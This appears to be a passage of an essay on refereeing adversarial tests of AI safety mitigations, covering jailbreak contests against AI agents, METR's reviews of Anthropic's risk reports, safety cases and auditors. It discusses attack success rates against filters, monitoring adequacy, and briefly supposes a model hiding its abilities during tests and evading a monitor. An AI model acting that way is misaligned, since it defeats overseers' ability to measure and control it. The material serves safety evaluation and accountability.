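Supporters and critics would learn almost nothing about who is right from a test with one attempt or 2,000. They should choose a number of attempts for which their predictions differ widely, which may be far from the midpoint between the numbers they prefer.

Unequal effort can also decide the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. A company can assign a whole department to a test, while its critics may be two doctoral students working in the evenings. Giving both sides the same number of attempts would not make up for this, so the budget should also cover computing and paid time. Blohm and colleagues recommend funding researchers, even with small grants, because it helps them justify their time and keeps them accountable.

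Critics may lack the access they need. Outsiders can't run a private filter on their own computers, and the company could block their accounts, limit their queries or update the filter halfway through. The agreement should therefore fix the filter's version, set the number of queries and protect critics from bans before the test starts. It should also give critics the right to publish, since a company could otherwise use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad result. The 2001 rules deal with this by letting the arbiter publish even if one side refuses to cooperate.

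The opposite danger is that the two sides get on too well. Kahneman found that his adversaries ended up on friendlier terms than they had started, and such friendliness could make critics less willing to embarrass a company. Critics who hope for a job, another contract or continued access also have a reason to be lenient. They might agree to a weak test, and readers would trust the result more because critics had approved it. Publishing the payments and inviting outsiders to comment on the plan would help, though outsiders may not respond. Blohm and colleagues invited open reviews of their teams' proposals and got few. A registered report is safer in this respect because the journal has to find reviewers before the test can go ahead.

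Even with a good test, the losing side may reinterpret the result. This isn't necessarily wrong, since the weakness it points to may be real, as the shortage of electrodes was. The rule giving each side one further experiment lets it check. Suppose 70 of the 200 attackers beat the filter, and the company says they succeeded only because they had read a full description of it. The company can use its extra experiment to repeat the test with new attackers who have no description. If about as many succeed, the company's explanation was wrong, but if hardly any do, the filter depends on keeping its description secret.

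## Who rules on the result

Two sides that agree on a test can still disagree about what happened in it. A neutral party then has to settle the dispute, which was Mellers's role between Hertwig and Kahneman. For tests of AI systems, this adjudicator could come from a public contest with an appeals process, an outside review of the developer's own safety argument, or a standing auditor.

### The rulings an adjudicator has to make

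Suppose graders record 14 successful attackers out of 200 in the test of the hypothetical filter. The filter passes with 12 or fewer, so the verdict so far is "undecided". Both sides then raise objections.

| Question | Dispute | Rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack stay within the rules? | An attacker opened a second account and succeeded on the 57th attempt | Only the first 50 attempts count, so this attacker failed |
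| Was the response harmful? | The company says one answer contains only general background | Two experts apply the written definition, and a third decides if they disagree |
| Does a departure from the plan matter? | A network fault cost three unsuccessful attackers an hour each | Those attackers get the hour back before anyone counts the results |
| Which verdict follows? | The company says 13 is close enough to 12 | The registered pass mark applies without exceptions |

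If the company wins the first two disputes and the three attackers still fail with their extra hour, the count falls to 12 and the filter passes, but if the company loses either dispute, the filter doesn't pass. An adjudicator who knows the count therefore knows that a single ruling could decide the test, so the adjudicator should rule on every disputed case before learning the total and, where possible, without knowing which side objected.

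Some departures from the plan are harder to repair. If the company updates the filter after 150 attackers have finished, the last 50 have tested a different product. The adjudicator can work out the verdict with and without those 50 results. If the verdict is the same, the update did not affect it. Otherwise, 50 new attackers should test the original version.

Both sides should be able to appeal, but only on limited grounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For example, the company could point out that the adjudicator had misread a log, but it couldn't argue at that stage that the pass mark was too strict.

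### Public contests with appeals

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AISI ran a month-long contest to make AI agents break their rules. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). An automated judge, which AISI helped to calibrate, assessed the attempts. AISI also reviewed all appeals by hand, and its American counterpart was a co-judge.

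The appeals could change a contestant's rank and prize money. The top five had 924 breaks each, so speed decided their order. Losing a single break on review would have dropped the winner to fifth place and cut their ranking prize from $2,000 to $1,000.

Appeals can also make a measured success rate less accurate. The grader in the earlier example recorded 18 of 20 real successes, but also 49 false ones. The contestants behind the two missed successes have a reason to appeal, and if they win, the recorded total rises from 67 to 69, although the true number is 20. Nobody credited with a false success has a reason to complain. Judges should therefore also check a random sample of the undisputed successes, or give developers the same right to appeal.

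AISI was a fairly independent judge because it had no model of its own in the contest. It was the main sponsor, and the top ten contestants won fast-tracked job interviews there and at Gray Swan, but neither fact gave it an obvious reason to favour one developer. Gray Swan was less clearly independent because it sells security services and works with AI companies, several of which co-sponsored the contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At the developers' request, it withheld the names of seven of the 22 models, so the public can't use those models' results to hold their developers to account.

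The contest had many skilled attackers, but they could only chat with the agents. The share of chats in which an attack succeeded ranged from 1.47% for the strongest model to 6.49% for the weakest. Nobody ran the same models with a particular mitigation switched off, so these figures don't measure how much any mitigation contributed. A contest designed to test a mitigation would need that baseline, and judges who don't know which version each contestant attacked.

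### Outside review of a developer's own case

An outside reviewer usually starts from the developer's argument that its system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about capabilities and mitigations in its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern whether safeguards such as monitoring would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. For one kind of hidden misalignment, Anthropic claims only that its mitigations are "somewhat likely" to work.

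METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, which they gave as their best guess. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

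A company could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer had agreed with its conclusion, and readers might assume that the reviewer had endorsed its mitigations. A simple calculation shows why they shouldn't. Let c be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe and tries to, and m the chance that the mitigations then fail to stop it. The risk is

R = c × m

Suppose c is 1%. The risk is 0.5% with poor mitigations that fail half the time and 0.02% with excellent ones that fail 2% of the time. A reviewer might call both risks low. If a more capable successor raises c to 40%, the risk becomes 20% with the poor mitigations and 0.8% with the excellent ones. The reviewer's agreement that the first model's risk was low would have been very weak evidence of whether the company's mitigations were poor or excellent.

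The October review also did not test the mitigations. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call it relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the claims, but they could not attack the monitoring system or rerun the company's experiments.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence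 of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR published both its original review and an updated one that covers Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company's first argument lacked.

Reviewers may also agree about the risk and disagree about whether the company applied its own rules correctly. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An adjudicator should therefore rule separately on the size of the risk, the strength of the evidence, how well each mitigation performed, and whether a result has crossed a threshold.

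### Challenging the argument on purpose

Developers tend to overlook weaknesses in systems they have built and want to release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend appointing challengers, some inside the company and some outside it, whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Because challengers succeed by finding those flaws, they are a check on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports the answer one wants.

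The challengers look for "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. For the invented filter, one defeater might be that the hired attackers were less skilled than real ones. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, or weaken the claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest deciding which defeaters to tackle first by considering four things:

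- how much the defeater would reduce confidence in the main claim
- whether it would break the logic of the argument
- how likely it is to be correct
- how much work it would take to resolve.

Small doubts about individual components can add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case that needed seven components to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven independent components would all hold with probability 0.993⁷, or about 0.95. If a challenger then reduces confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the fragment falls to about 77%.

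The calculation is less discouraging when a claim has several independent lines of support. If either of two arguments would establish the claim, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But the two arguments may share a weakness. In a case that relies on both limited capabilities and good monitoring, both arguments could fail if the model hides its abilities during tests and also evades the monitor.

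Barrett and colleagues found it hard to assign credible probabilities, though they think the attempt can improve a safety case. They propose having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if they rest on the same assumptions as the developer's.

A separate adjudicator can rule on whether the developer has answered each objection and publish the objections that remain. The developer shouldn't make this decision, and neither should the challengers, who may be reluctant to give up a good objection. The rules should require challengers to explain how a flaw could change the verdict, since anyone can keep listing remote possibilities.

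### Standing auditors

A standing auditor would examine a company repeatedly under common rules, instead of negotiating terms for each review. Brundage and colleagues propose a system for auditing the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. Auditors would see non-public information, interview staff and choose their own measures of success, though a company might prefer them to confirm results on measures it had already picked. Letting auditors choose the measures matters for mitigations because whoever chooses the attack and metric can largely determine the result, as the two teams' tests of the filter showed.

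Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by it at the highest. The proposal recommends the first level, which was the best existing practice in January 2026, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the upper two aren't yet feasible. An audit report should state its level so that readers don't mistake a check of the company's paperwork for an independent test.

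The proposal also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from greater demand for audits. But they also know the work well, and the proposed oversight would apply to their own employers.

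Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic signed the accord, and by October 2026 it was working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The auditors' value will depend on what they can examine and whether they can publish an unfavourable result.

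Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of auditing may be premature. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that investigators should first produce much more evidence. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim such as "catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated", which has no number that a result could contradict. It applies much less to the claim that at most 10% of skilled attackers will beat a filter within 50 attempts. Auditors could start with narrow claims like this one while researchers work on the larger ones.

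| | Public contest | Outside review | Standing auditor, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good if the judges have no stake in the models | Depends on the contract and on personal ties | Common rules and oversight of the auditors |
| Access | Usually only what a user sees | From one internal report to near-employee access | Internal records, staff and the models themselves |
| Expertise | Many attackers, plus trained judges | A small specialist team | Accredited firms, working together if necessary |
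| Payment | Sponsors fund prizes and judging | Varies with the agreement | Often the audited company, unless another model replaces this |

### Paid and friendly assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Banning equity removes one reason to want a favourable result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a similar one.

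*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough for this role, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

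These are serious weaknesses, though METR's reviews suggest that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic gives it. It publicly rejected the February evidence and found the August evidence on misalignment far from adequate. Nobody knows whether a reviewer without those ties would have been harsher or found more problems. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer who can only publish a warning can't stop a release. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. But few people can judge these systems well, and many of them already know one another, so strict rules on personal ties could leave a company with auditors who have less expertise.

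A company could also choose among assessors until it finds a lenient one. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a weak filter. If the company consults five, and their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Naming the adjudicator in the test's registration would help, as would a fee that is paid in advance and is the same for every verdict. A third party could also collect fees from all the companies and assign the auditors, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a particular client.

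### Evidence the public can't see

Some evidence about mitigations has to remain secret. A working jailbreak could help real attackers, and Anthropic says details such as computing and training information are commercially sensitive. The public then has to trust an adjudicator who has seen evidence that the public hasn't.

How a company uses its right to withhold information matters more than whether it has that right. In the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The following month, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information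 could speed up other AI developers.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that part of the argument is missing, but they can't check METR's reading of it. This limitation matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

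Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated carefully or favoured the company. Brundage and colleagues accept summarised or redacted public reports, as long as the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full version. For the invented filter, the adjudicator could keep the successful prompts secret but publish the number of disputes, the reason for each ruling and the final count. A second adjudicator could then rule independently on a random sample of the secret cases, and both could publish how often they agreed.

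Reviewers who see both the public and private versions of a company's argument can also tell readers whether the redactions make the evidence look stronger than it is. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

### Claims that nobody outside has checked

Most research papers on mitigations have no adjudicator beyond ordinary peer review. This is consistent with Navaie's pilot study, in which none of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim. Four of the papers covered training models with human feedback, three red-teaming or safety evaluation, two models' internal workings and one robustness. The registered plan for the full study calls for at least 30 randomly chosen papers and a second coder from outside.

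The pilot may understate how often outsiders eventually check a claim. A paper can cite a replication of its own result only if someone finishes one before publication, and the adaptive attacks on published defences came later. The pilot is better evidence that researchers rarely arrange independent checks before they publish. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations substantively, but a team can't be relied on to find every flaw in its own work.

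Navaie proposes a code of practice with eight principles. Two of these are commissioning at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim and publishing critics' reports alongside the paper. The others include registering hypotheses, reporting failures, matching claims to the evidence and keeping a record of uncertainties. Researchers who withhold material would have to list it, give their reasons, explain how a qualified person could get access, and state when they would reconsider.

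Assessors score each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper clearly meets the standard. If they are unsure between two scores, they normally give the lower one. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between assessors was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for a new scoring system, but it doesn't show that papers with high scores are more likely to be correct. Testing that would require scoring papers first and then checking which of their claims survived independent attacks.

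The code applies to research claims and doesn't certify systems as safe. A hostile replication for every paper would be expensive, so journals could begin with claims that a company intends to rely on when it releases a model.

### When a verdict expires

An adjudicator's verdict applies to the version tested, but companies change their systems often. METR's November review covered the models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional thorough audits, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for smaller changes.

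The verdict on the invented filter should therefore name the exact versions of the filter and the chatbot, and list the changes that would cancel it. Putting a more capable chatbot behind the same filter should cancel the verdict, because successful attacks could then yield more dangerous help. A looser blocking threshold should also cancel it, but a change to the website's colour should not.

After a small update, the company can rerun the old attacks with little effort to see whether any now succeed. But this is a static test, and a good result wouldn't show whether new attackers could exploit the change. A quick adaptive test could use 29 new attackers working separately. If all of them failed, the company could reject a true attack success rate of 10% or more at the usual 5% level. This test is hard to pass, though, because even if the true rate were 5%, all 29 would fail only about 23%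 of the time.

The company might then want to repeat the full test with 200 attackers whenever the filter fails the quick one. That would give a bad filter two chances to pass. If its true rate were exactly 10%, its chance of passing would rise from about 3% with the full test alone to nearly 8% with both. The adjudicator should therefore approve the whole sequence, with stricter pass marks, before the first new attacker begins.
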